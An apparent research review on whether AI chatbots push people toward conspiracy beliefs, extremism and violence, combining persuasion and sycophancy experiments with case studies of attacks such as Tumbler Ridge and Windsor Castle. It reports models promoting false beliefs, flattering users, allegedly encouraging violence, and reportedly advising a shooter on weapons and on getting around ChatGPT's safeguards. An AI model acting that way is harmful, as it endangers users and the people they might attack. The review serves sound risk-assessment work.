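Conspiracy theories are closer to extremist beliefs than most political views are, because they often blame a hidden enemy. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. An OpenAI model then argued against it for three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, according to Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024). The effect was still present two months later, as *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025)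 notes.

A follow-up, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models could also increase belief in conspiracy theories. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version, with safeguards, raised belief almost as much, by 11.9 points.

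Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to promote a theory. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its effect to 4.6 points, though it could still mislead people a little by selecting true facts that suggested a false conclusion.

Some people's beliefs changed much more than the average. In the first of the four experiments, 7% of the people who heard arguments for a conspiracy theory moved at least 40 points toward believing it, enough to take someone from unsure to nearly certain. Arguments against the theory produced changes that large in 16% of people. Nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted, because the researchers had a duty to correct them at once. After a second conversation that rebutted the false claims, belief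 fell below where it had started.

The 13.6-point rise equals 1.19 standard deviations, which is large because the ratings it is divided by varied little at the start, when everyone in the experiment was unsure. Points on the scale are a safer way to compare these studies.

### Arguments fitted to the person

Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalization made chatbots only very slightly more persuasive, despite the common fear that a chatbot will use what it knows about someone to exploit his weaknesses. Giving models the participants' initial views and, in some versions, details such as age and party increased the persuasive effect by 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64).

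Responding to what people say seems to matter more. In the same study, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message the model had written, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) complicates this result. Its two experiments, with 2,193 American adults, removed one feature of the debunking conversations at a time. The effect persisted when one message replaced the whole conversation, when the replies were half as long, and when the exchange was presented as a debate. It weakened substantially only when the model was told to persuade without evidence or reasoning.

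The two findings are compatible if the benefit comes from answering the person's own reasons. The single message in *Just the Facts* did this, since each participant had first explained what they believed and why, but a message written for everybody cannot. Experiments thus provide good evidence that arguments tailored to the person work, at least when the facts support them. Whether a model could find equally effective reasons for killing someone is conjecture.

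### Unlimited patience

A chatbot can raise the same subject every day, while a human recruiter gets tired or moves on to someone more promising. The single-message result is evidence against the idea that models persuade people by wearing them down. However, the only long trial of repeated persuasion concerned a policy that few people feel strongly about.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment on 3,160 American voters who had already used a custom chatbot for a month. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's by 0.36, about ten times as much.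 On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points respectively.

The hidden persuader had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy. Participants whose earlier chats suggested many openings had more than twice as many conversations containing persuasion as those with few, but they were no more persuaded. The mentions were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version. Participants also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it.

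The trial is good evidence that a company or government could not easily use a chatbot to covertly move ordinary users toward a view they reject. It is weaker evidence about a chatbot that reinforces a grievance the user already has. Such a user brings up the grievance himself, perhaps daily, and is unlikely to be annoyed by a chatbot that agrees with him. The trial does not show how months of agreement would affect him.

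### Agreement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal conduct. In experiments with 2,405 people, one interaction with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a quarrel and repair it. An earlier version of the study, summarized in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025), found that participants also became surer that they were in the right. The experiments dealt with quarrels rather than political causes, but the belief that one's own side has done nothing wrong is part of many extremist grievances.

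The most direct test on politics is *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025). Its 3,285 participants discussed gun control, abortion, immigration or health care with a chatbot that agreed with them, challenged them or had no special instructions. Iyer reports that the agreeing chatbot made attitudes 2.68 points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while the challenging one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. The chatbot without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity.

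The facts a sycophantic chatbot supplied, rather than its flattery, apparently made people more extreme. The sycophantic chatbot increased extremity compared with a challenging one only when both supplied facts. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Participants also judged the sycophantic chatbot unbiased and the challenging one highly biased, so users may not notice that they are hearing only one side.

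In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 participants made decisions in 30 kinds of task, including investing money, sharing it with strangers and judging public policies. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and the chatbot then offered 63% more arguments for that leaning than against it. Yet participants with opposite leanings who used the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot. Even a much more sycophantic version did not leave them further apart than having no chatbot. Of 249 experts asked to predict the result, 82% had expected AI advice to drive people apart.

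Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that a flattering adviser still passes on useful information and that experienced users discount the flattery. Less frequent AI users converged less, which fits this explanation. The result makes it hard to argue that sycophancy polarizes people in general. It applies less well to extremism, because few people build their identity around an investment decision, and an angry user may not want the information they lack.

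There is also a theoretical reason to worry. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model in which a user proposes a hunch, the AI affirms it, and the user returns with a bolder version. In this model, even a perfectly rational user can become confident in something false. The model shows that such a spiral is possible, but only data from real conversations could show how common it is.

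### Attachment to a companion

Some users treat a chatbot as a friend or partner. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that 33% had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. The participants then talked with a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. By adjusting the model's internal activity, the researchers could make it seek a relationship with the user, for instance by sharing invented personal details, or make it cold and formal.

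People who used the warmer versions felt about 10 points more understood on a 100-point scale and 6 points sadder when conversations ended. Their attachment grew over time, even as the warm models' lead in how engaging they were shrank from 11 points to 4. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to users' mental or social health.

The idea that attachment to a chatbot leads to extreme beliefs is mostly conjecture. It has some indirect support. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, whether the model argued for or against the conspiracy theory. In the basic-income trial, users who trusted the chatbot also changed their views more than others, but the difference was not statistically significant. No one has shown that users adopt a companion chatbot's politics because they are attached to it.

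### Nobody to object

Friends, relatives and colleagues often contradict an extreme claim before it becomes a settled belief. In the conspiracy experiments, the correction at the end more than reversed the effect of the false arguments, which suggests that a quick objection can do a lot. But that correction came within minutes from another well-informed chatbot, and participants learned that the first one had deceived them, so it had advantages that a worried relative lacks.

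A chatbot might also reduce how often people hear objections, because users may talk to other people less if they find it less rewarding. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports this change in how interaction feels over several weeks of use.

A belief may also go unchallenged because the person doesn't voice it. In one of the conspiracy experiments, 1,272 people wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Hearing arguments for a theory raised their private belief but barely changed their willingness to post in its favor. This is reassuring about the spread of false claims online but could be bad for the individual, because friends can't object to a belief they never hear about. Together, these findings support only parts of the mechanism. No experiment has compared isolated users with users whose friends know what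 they are discussing, which would be needed to test it as a whole.

### Support for violence and willingness to act

None of these studies measured support for political violence, but one other experiment did, using a model to try to calm people down. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,042 Americans about a week after the activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated in September 2025, all of whom suspected a conspiracy behind the killing. A debunking conversation lowered that belief by 7.5 points compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic. Support for political violence did not change, averaging 12.1 after debunking and 12.0 in the control group.

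Support started too low to fall much, and although it could have risen a lot, nobody was trying to raise it. Researchers cannot ethically try, so some simulate people instead. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026), one language model tries to influence another that plays a person based on survey data. This test is harmless and cheap, but it measures how models react to persuasion, so we may learn little about humans from it.

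Stated attitudes are also a poor guide to action, as the earlier research on radicalization found. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues studied this gap between attitudes and action with chatbots in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026). In two experiments with a total of 14,779 British adults, models tried to persuade people to add their names and email addresses to real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

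The versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second, though with so few versions, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. A clearer difference between the two effects is that attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who already supported it.

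If violence followed a similar pattern, a chatbot would be most dangerous when talking to people who already approve of violence, and an evaluation that measured only changes in opinion would miss the danger. That assumption is very uncertain, because signing a petition takes a minute and risks nothing, whereas an attacker risks prison or death and has to overcome a strong aversion to killing.

### Who has these conversations

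Participants in these experiments were mostly paid volunteers recruited online from the general public. They differ from people who seek out extreme conversations, and this difference distorts the evidence in two ways.

Self-selection makes chatbots appear to radicalize people in records of real use. Suppose that 5% of people approve of political violence and that they are ten times as likely as everyone else to seek out a chatbot with an extremist persona. About a third of that chatbot's users will then approve of violence before they start using it. A researcher who surveyed them later would find many extremists even if the conversations had no effect. Most such users must currently select themselves because, as Allen (2025) points out in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*, until extremist chatbots can actively look for people, a recruit has to find one and choose to keep following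 it.

Selection also makes the experiments uninformative about the people most at risk of violence. If one person in 10,000 were at serious risk, even the study with 76,977 participants would have included only about eight of them, spread over 19 models and hundreds of issues. Even a large effect on those eight would barely have changed the average.

Such people could be easier or harder to influence than the average participant. They may be lonely, have few other sources of advice, and trust the chatbot more. But they may also hold firmer views, which a chatbot could strengthen less. In the conspiracy experiments, the estimated gap between the effects of arguing for and against a theory was 39 points for the most persuadable quarter of participants and 17.5 points for the least persuadable quarter. Frequent users of AI were more resistant. That is reassuring about heavy users in general,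 but people who use AI at work are very different from people who spend their evenings with a companion app.

Political conversations with language models are rare, but that is reassuring only about the average user. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and 5.75% touched on politics or social issues more broadly. Those conversations are probably not spread evenly across users, and an obsessed user could have more of them in a week than most people have in a year.

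### Models that talk people down

The ability to argue with one person at length also makes chatbots useful against extreme beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conspiracy belief fell by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. After the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, a debunking conversation still lowered conspiracy belief by about 7 points among 472 Americans. The model relied more on urging caution and asking questions than it does with older theories.

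Some of the benefit carried over to later events. When police found another gunman near Trump two months later, people who had had the debunking conversation were less likely to think the truth would stay hidden. In the experiment after Charlie Kirk's death, participants were no less suspicious about a new mass shooting a month later, but they scored 3.3 points lower on general belief in conspiracies.

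Chatbots can moderate political views too. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two trials with 811 and 838 Americans. In the first, a chatbot moderated people's positions on American support for Ukraine. The effects lasted for a month, although paid humans and written texts did about as well. In *Depolarization Through Conversations With AI* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026), chatbots argued against the most polarized views of 1,035 people and made those views less polarized. When the chatbot also listened well, participants felt warmer toward their opponents.

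Changing how people treat a group may not require changing what they think of it. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) tested four kinds of conversation in a British experiment with 554 people. A role-play that asked people to take a refugee's perspective raised support for refugees by 8.7 percentage points more than debunking did, but none of the conversations changed participants' perceptions of refugees.

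Prevention workers have much less evidence to rely on. Blasiak (2026), in *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE*, writes that the potential benefits of chatbots remain largely untested in work to prevent violent extremism. Evidence is also weak for the long-term effects of other online methods, such as advertisements that direct people searching for extremist material to other content. Organizations can count clicks, but a click does not show that anyone changed their mind. Practitioners Blasiak consulted agreed that a chatbot should help people reach a human counselor rather than replace one. They feared that people who discovered they had been confiding in a machine might never ask for help again.

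Getting people to use such a chatbot may be harder than making it persuasive. The trials paid participants to engage with arguments against their views, but outside a trial people can leave the conversation. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently preferred agreeable chatbots to ones that challenged them. A chatbot that hardens a belief can therefore keep its users more easily than one that weakens it.

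Ordinary assistants partly avoid this problem because people open them for other reasons and may meet an objection they did not ask for. RSIS's *Can AI Systems Radicalise Users?* surveyed 18 AI systems and one persona modeled on an Islamist thinker, and found that all of them rejected jihadism. Users also do not want unlimited flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extremely sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one.

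### Why the net effect could have either sign

Chatbots can weaken extreme beliefs in some people while strengthening them in others. For example, among 100,000 users who sympathize with a violent cause, conversations with chatbots might lead 3,000 to give it up and make another 300 more committed. Survey results would show a clear success overall, despite the 300 who became more committed.

Whether violence falls depends on how much more dangerous the 300 have become. If each person's yearly chance of attacking was p at the start, the departure of 3,000 people reduces expected attacks by 3,000p a year. If the chance rises by 5p for each of the 300, they add 1,500p, and violence falls. If it rises by 20p, they add 6,000p, and violence increases, even though ten people have left the cause for every one who has hardened. The break-even point is a rise of 10p, and no experiment comes close to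 measuring the actual rise.

The effect also depends on what the chatbot replaces. A user who would otherwise have spent the evening on an extremist forum may be safer with an assistant that rejects violence, but one who would have gone out with friends may not be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than a group of elite debaters that included four world champions. A chatbot built for recruitment might therefore argue better than a human recruiter, but it could not offer a place in a movement.

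Ideological polarization can rise while hostility falls. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found that using models in online debates was associated with stronger ideological alignment but less animosity toward opponents. The drop in animosity might matter more for violence than the stronger alignment.

### A range for the effect on belief

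The effect depends heavily on the kind of conversation, so a single figure would be misleading. The ranges below are judgments based on the experiments, not statistical intervals. They show the change in belief in points on a 100-point scale, where a positive number means the belief became more extreme or more conspiratorial.

| Kind of conversation | Plausible average change | Basis |
|---|---|---|
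| Ordinary use of a general assistant | −2 to +1 | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by about 1 point; a challenging chatbot reduced extremity by about 2 |
| A chatbot that keeps agreeing with the user's politics | 0 to +5 | Brief chats added about 3 points; the upper end allows for repetition |
| A model told to promote a false belief to someone unsure | +5 to +23 | From GPT-4o limited to accurate arguments up to the most persuasive newer model |
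| A model told to argue against such a belief | −7 to −25 | From breaking news up to the most persuasive newer model |

The figures for deliberate persuasion apply to the minutes after a conversation. If false beliefs faded as fast as the political opinions in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, the third range would shrink to roughly 2 to 9 points after a month. The second range is the most relevant to a lonely user with a grievance, but it is also the least certain because no trial has followed such users through months of talking to a model that agrees with them.

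Chatbots may change support for violence less than they change these beliefs, since most people have strong moral objections to violence, but no experiment allows an estimate of the difference. No study has tested whether talking to a chatbot makes a person more or less likely to attack someone.

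## What the recorded attacks involving chatbots show

No experiment can test whether a chatbot makes someone more likely to attack, so the closest evidence comes from past attacks. Police and journalists have found chatbot conversations in a growing number of these cases. The conversations show what the attacker asked and how the model answered, but what he would have done without the model can only be inferred.

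### How to attribute an attack to a model

A chatbot can contribute to an attack by supplying a motive or helping with planning, but an attacker may also have used one for neither purpose. Timing is the best clue to whether the chatbot supplied the motive. If a man wrote about killing before he first used the chatbot, it did not give him the idea, though it may have kept him from dropping it. The significance of any planning help depends on whether he could easily have found it elsewhere and whether it changed the outcome.

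Both judgments are matters of probability. Suppose that an attack killed eight people, and that an investigator sees a 90% chance that it would have happened without the chatbot and would then have killed seven. The expected number of deaths attributable to the chatbot is

8 − (0.9 × 7) = 1.7

The chatbot can accurately be linked to eight deaths, but attributing all eight to it would overstate its contribution almost fivefold.

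Evidence about an incident varies in quality. Chat logs show what the model wrote, while a lawsuit contains one side's allegations. Even a conviction rarely establishes whether a chatbot influenced the attacker, because a criminal court only decides whether the defendant is guilty.

The table applies these questions to five cases. The last column is a judgment from the public evidence, not a finding by any court.

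| Case | Victims killed | Did the chatbot supply motive? | Did it help with planning? | Would the attack have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windsor Castle, 2021 | 0 | It apparently encouraged an existing plan | It discussed the plan; no sign of important help | Unclear |
| Pirkkala, 2025 | 0 | No public evidence | Yes, according to court documents | Probably |
| Palm Springs, 2025 | 0 | No public evidence | Yes, according to prosecutors | Probably |
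| Florida State University, 2025 | 2 | Alleged in a lawsuit | Yes, according to chat logs | Probably |
| Tumbler Ridge, 2026 | 8 | Alleged | Alleged, with some support in a court ruling | Unclear |

### From Windsor Castle to Florida

Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, spent several weeks talking to "Sarai", a companion he had created on the app Replika, before he went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow. Allen describes his stated motive as revenge for the 1919 Amritsar massacre, in which British-led troops shot hundreds of Indians. This motive was mixed with a Star Wars fantasy that Sarai allegedly indulged. Chail thought of Sarai as an angel whom he would rejoin in the afterlife, so the chatbot was part of what he hoped to gain by dying.

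But Sarai probably did not give him the idea. At his sentencing in 2023, the court heard that he had applied to join the Ministry of Defence Police and the Grenadier Guards to get near the royal family. The judge found that he had acted on homicidal thoughts before he became psychotic. An acquaintance who objected might have talked him out of it during those weeks, but Sarai encouraged him. The effect of that encouragement cannot be separated from the effect of his illness.

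The Pirkkala case mainly concerns planning. In May 2025, a teenage boy stabbed three 14-year-old girls at his school in Finland, all of whom survived. Mother Jones (2026), citing CNN's account of court documents, reports that he used ChatGPT for nearly four months to prepare, making hundreds of queries, including some about mass killings and hiding evidence. A knife attack on classmates takes so little expertise that he could almost certainly have carried one out without help. Returning to the subject for months may have strengthened his resolve, but no public evidence shows that the chatbot's answers did.

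Guy Edward Bartkus set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025, killing himself and injuring four people. Allen lists the bombing among the cases in which an extremist used AI for planning, and federal prosecutors said that Bartkus had researched explosives with an AI chat program. They also charged Daniel Park, who shared Bartkus's belief that people should not have children, with supplying bomb-making materials. Park died in custody before trial. If the prosecutors were right, Bartkus already had a supplier and an ideological ally. The AI may have made his bomb more effective, but it was probably not why he built it.

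The best-documented chatbot conversations are those that preceded the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people and injured six. WCTV, a local television station, obtained the alleged shooter's ChatGPT logs from a state attorney's office. According to Mother Jones, he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts and asked about the legal fate of school shooters. Minutes before the shooting, he asked a practical question about his gun, and the chatbot answered it. Someone who needs to ask at that point might fail or hesitate without an answer, so the chatbot's help may have affected the outcome, although the same information was easy to find elsewhere.

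A woman whose husband was killed in the shooting is suing OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes her claim that ChatGPT encouraged the attack, which goes well beyond answering practical questions. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the man planned and had no duty to warn anyone. After learning of the shooting in late April, it found an account it believed was his and gave the information to the police. OpenAI also cites the First Amendment's protection of free speech as a defense, which she disputes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

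### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter

Tumbler Ridge is the deadliest of the five cases and the only one in which OpenAI has acknowledged noticing the user months beforehand. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in the small British Columbia town. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

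OpenAI's automated system had flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025, and the company sent it to human reviewers. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company banned the account but did not tell the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for doing so. Mother Jones describes a debate among employees about whether to call the police, which company leaders settled. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that two reviewers believed Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

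After the ban, she used ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognizing banned users who opened new accounts, but the company found hers only after her name became public. It then gave that account to the police.

O'Leary's letter, sent 16 days after the shooting, listed several changes:

- OpenAI had loosened its criteria for contacting the police, so that a case could qualify even if the user had not discussed a target, a method and a time. Mental health and behavioral experts now help to assess difficult cases.
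- It would set up direct contacts with Canadian police and refer users in distress to local services.
- It would improve its detection of banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds at which its automated systems flag violent activity.

O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June. The letter dates the work with outside experts to "several months ago", so some of the changes may have preceded the shooting. The letter does not mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologized to the town because the company had not alerted the police.

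What ChatGPT told her is less certain. Two Mother Jones articles in the fall of 2026 described conversations in which the chatbot reportedly praised a weapon accessory she had made, advised her on improving it, and told her how to get around its safeguards. The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) notes that the first article did not disclose its sources and the second relied on unnamed ones. The magazine's parent organization is also suing OpenAI over copyright. A December 3 court ruling has since given some support to part of the account. It refers to conversations involving "tactical advice and operational guidance" on weapons, as quoted in The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

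Van Rootselaar had also shown many warning signs outside ChatGPT. She had a history of suicidal thoughts, involuntary hospitalization and heavy use of violent and extremist material online, according to Mother Jones. Police had once taken guns from the home and later returned them, though she did not use those guns in the attack. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge documents reveal school shooter was 'obsessed' with guns* reports similar evidence from court documents. This history makes it less likely that the chatbot created her wish to kill, but months of approving replies could still have made her more likely to act.

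### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

Victims' families filed the first seven lawsuits in April 2026, and survivors filed 30 more around the start of September, according to a news report reproduced by the law firm Edelson. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier blamed the new suits on OpenAI walking away from mediation. By November 19 there were 41 suits, including ones from the province and the local school district.

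OpenAI wants the federal court in California to dismiss all of the Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) describes dozens of motions that the company filed in September. In November, OpenAI argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots and that it had no duty to warn the police. Mark Stacey, a plaintiff whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for Van Rootselaar. OpenAI responds that neither the company nor the chatbot is a licensed psychotherapist.

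The December 3 ruling concerned access to documents, not liability. Over OpenAI's objections, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the chat logs on December 8, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. The logs should make it possible to check the magazine's account and see whether the chatbot encouraged or discouraged violence. A coroner's inquest will also examine AI's role, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

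The families could win even if ChatGPT's replies had no effect on Van Rootselaar, because a court could find that OpenAI should have called the police. Whether a call would have prevented the attack is a question about monitoring users. Only the effect of the replies is relevant to what a misuse evaluation of the model could have caught.

### Whether Chail is still the only case

By December 2025, Allen had listed five cases from that year in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed attack planning, including a foiled plot in Singapore and an attempted knife attack on Israeli police. Hall had written earlier that he knew of only one such case worldwide, Chail's.

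Allen nevertheless judged that Chail's was the only confirmed case of a chatbot aiding someone's self-radicalization toward political violence. He mentioned a possible second case, involving a young person, that was still before the French courts. "Aiding" fits Chail's case because the chatbot seems to have reinforced a plan he already had.

The most serious challenge to Allen's judgment is the case of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida who died in 2025. His family sued Google in March 2026. The family alleges, according to The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization*, that Gavalas first used Google's Gemini chatbot for travel planning and help with writing. They allege that it then told him it loved him, convinced him that federal agents were watching him, and sent him to Miami International Airport to destroy a truck and any witnesses. Mother Jones,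 also drawing on the lawsuit, reports that he was armed. No truck appeared, and he later killed himself, allegedly with the chatbot's encouragement. Google said the conversations were part of a lengthy role-play and conceded that its models are not perfect.

No court has tested the family's account, but if it is true, Gemini supplied Gavalas's entire motive. No one has shown that Sarai did the same. Gavalas seems to have been acting on a delusion rather than for an ideological cause, although The New Republic treats the case as radicalization.

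The chatbot's influence is also unproven in two other cases. In Pittsburgh, a man pleaded guilty in March 2026 to stalking and threatening 11 women. Mother Jones, citing court documents, reports that he treated ChatGPT as a friend and therapist and used it to justify his views. His plea does not establish that the chatbot influenced his crimes. In Connecticut, a lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the paranoia of a man who killed his 83-year-old mother and himself in August 2025. Neither man appears to have had a political aim.

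Allen's judgment therefore still holds for confirmed cases of political violence. But an estimate of deaths that counts only political violence would leave out a good deal. A chatbot may confirm a paranoid belief in much the same way that it confirms a political grievance, and the more serious allegations so far concern paranoia.

### Twelve plots and seventy deaths

Two organizations have tried to collect cases systematically. One is the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague. Its October 2026 analysis, *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI*, identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. The analysis covers twelve plots, so one may be older.

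ICCT looked for operational use and excluded propaganda. That is a sensible way to study planning, but the collection cannot show how often chatbots give people a motive to attack. It would omit a man whom a chatbot persuaded to attack if he never asked it for practical help. Twelve plots involving AI also cannot show whether AI made them more dangerous without a comparison to similar plots that did not involve it. Eleven plots in almost two years is also few compared with the 53 terrorist attacks that the Institute for Economics & Peace counted in Western countries in 2025 alone.

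The collection's restriction to Western plots may matter more. ICCT cites interviews by Cambridge researchers in which militants from Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, said of AI chatbots that they "use it a lot". They were seeking more powerful explosives and better tactics. Since nearly all terrorism deaths occur in countries at war, this use could matter more than all the plots in the collection. Interviews can show that militants use chatbots and find them helpful, but not how many more people they kill as a result.

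Tech Against Terrorism, a nonprofit based in London, tracks a wider range of cases. Its July press release, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), reported that its incident tracker held more than 30 public cases in which AI was an "operational assistant". The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were "linked to" more than 70 deaths. They include mass violence as well as terrorism and violent extremism, so a school shooter without a political cause can qualify. The press release does not list the cases or explain how the organization assigned deaths to them.

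"Linked to" means only that people died in an attack that also involved AI. If the tracker counts everyone who died in each attack, it includes the eight deaths at Tumbler Ridge whether or not ChatGPT changed the outcome. It would also include the more than a dozen people killed in the explosion near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the explosion. The cell may have learned something it needed, or only what it could have found elsewhere.

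Estimating how many of the 70 linked deaths AI caused requires knowing what fraction is attributable to it, which nobody has estimated. If the fraction were 5%, AI would account for three or four of the deaths, and if it were 50%, for 35. The distinction between linked and caused deaths is also easily lost when the deaths are reported. The headline of an article on the Czech news site Novinky.cz, *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých*, calls the 70 deaths "confirmed", although the article's summary attributes the link to the organization.

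### Hidden conversations and chance users

These collections almost certainly miss cases, because usually only the AI company can see a chat, whereas strangers can see and report a violent post on social media. Threat assessment specialists, who help schools and employers judge whether someone is dangerous, told Mother Jones about confidential cases involving chatbots. One specialist had seen about half a dozen, mostly concerning violence at work. Chats on business accounts are even harder to observe, because the terms of those accounts largely prevent the AI company from seeing them. OpenAI had more than 9 million users on such plans in early 2026.

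Cases in which a chatbot supplied the motive are probably the easiest to miss. A question about weapons stands out when a detective searches a phone, while months of sympathetic replies about a grievance may look like ordinary conversation. Police who already have a confession and a weapon also have little reason to read thousands of messages. The shortage of confirmed radicalization cases is therefore only weak evidence that such radicalization is rare.

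Widespread use creates the opposite bias. ChatGPT had more than 800 million users by the spring of 2026, so some attackers will have used it just as they use a search engine or a map. If half of all potential attackers used chatbots for ordinary reasons, about half of actual attackers would have a chat history even if chatbots had no effect on violence. That share would rise as more people took up chatbots, which would look like a growing threat.

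Counting only operational use reduces this problem but does not remove it, because people now ask chatbots what they used to type into search engines. After a suicidal veteran blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas in January 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him information already available online, along with warnings. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the comparison with search engines is fair for planning help.

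Incident records also leave out any attacks that chatbots prevented. If a chatbot talks someone out of a shooting, there is no incident to report or record. So even a complete list of attacks involving chatbots could not show whether chatbots increase or reduce violence overall.

A better study would start with people the police had investigated for threats, and compare the chatbot conversations of those who later attacked with the conversations of those who did not. It would have to account for other differences between the two groups, such as mental illness and access to guns. It would also need chat logs from the companies, case files from the police, and enough attackers to compare. Because these attacks are rare, that could mean pooling cases from many countries.

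## Testing a model for radicalization risk

Testers can find out how a chatbot treats someone drifting toward violence by playing that person in a conversation and scoring the replies. This is quick and puts nobody at risk. But the danger depends on how the replies affect real users, which the scores don't measure.

Two tests from 2026 show how to build such an evaluation and where it can go wrong. In the first, Dukić and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism, held 180 conversations with ten chatbots and scored about 1,800 replies, with a grant from UK AISI. The second is Elevate, a benchmark from the Christchurch Call Foundation, which brings governments, technology companies and civil society together against online terrorism. In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Jankowicz (2026) interviewed Mackenzie Rice, an adviser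 at the foundation, about testing 11 chatbots with Elevate.

### Choosing a stage

ISD simulated users at three phases of radicalization. In its "extremism priming" conversations, the user was curious or aggrieved but held no extremist views. In "reinforcement", the user already held such views, and in "behavioural escalation", the user wanted to act on them. Each phase had its own conversations, so no user moved from curiosity to planning.

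Elevate focuses on what happens before anyone plans an attack. In its exploration scenarios, users look for information, and the chatbot should notice a risk and refuse or hold back part of the answer. In its expression scenarios, users air a grievance, and the chatbot should avoid making them more extreme.

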